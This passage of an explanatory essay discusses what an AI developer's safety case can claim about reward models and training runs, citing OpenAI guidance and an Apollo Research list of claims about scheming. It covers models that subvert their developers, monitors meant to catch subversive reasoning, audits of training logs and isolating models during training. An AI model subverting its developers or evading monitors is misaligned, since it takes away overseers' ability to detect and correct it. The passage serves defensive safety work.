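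Another guideline, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, is that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including any grading it did, so that they can undo the effects. Keeping these records is much easier than finding a grader's faults, and with them a developer would at least know which policies to retrain.

### What a case could claim about a reward model

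In a safety case, the developer could claim that the intended network supplied every reward, that the developer had repaired a list of known faults, and that the failure rate on a stated kind of response was below a stated limit. If the developer used only selection, it could also claim a cap on how much more likely any response had become. It could not honestly claim that the reward model scores every possible response correctly.

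It might also make a claim about the training run itself. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to continue safely:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
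4. Monitors would detect reasoning aimed at subversion.

The first claim is much easier to check than a claim that the reward model is correct. Part of it concerns only a finite set, the responses that the policy wrote during training and the rewards they received. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A developer could run several monitors over the entire record and have people read whatever the monitors flagged, along with a random sample of the rest.

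If the record held ten million responses and people read 3,000 of the unflagged ones without finding any subversion, up to about 10,000 subversive responses could still remain, at 95% confidence. Even if the record were clean, the policy could have learned a harmful habit from responses that looked harmless. The other claims, about the finished model's behaviour, are therefore also needed.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi welcomes OpenAI's proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He especially worries about an approach that lists risks. The same concern applies to a list of faults repaired in a reward model.

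*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends more heavily on isolating and monitoring the model. It also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A safety case that relies on isolation can tolerate a faulty reward model during training, provided the isolation holds. At deployment, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls around the system, but the policy gains wider access and retains any habits it learned from a faulty reward model.
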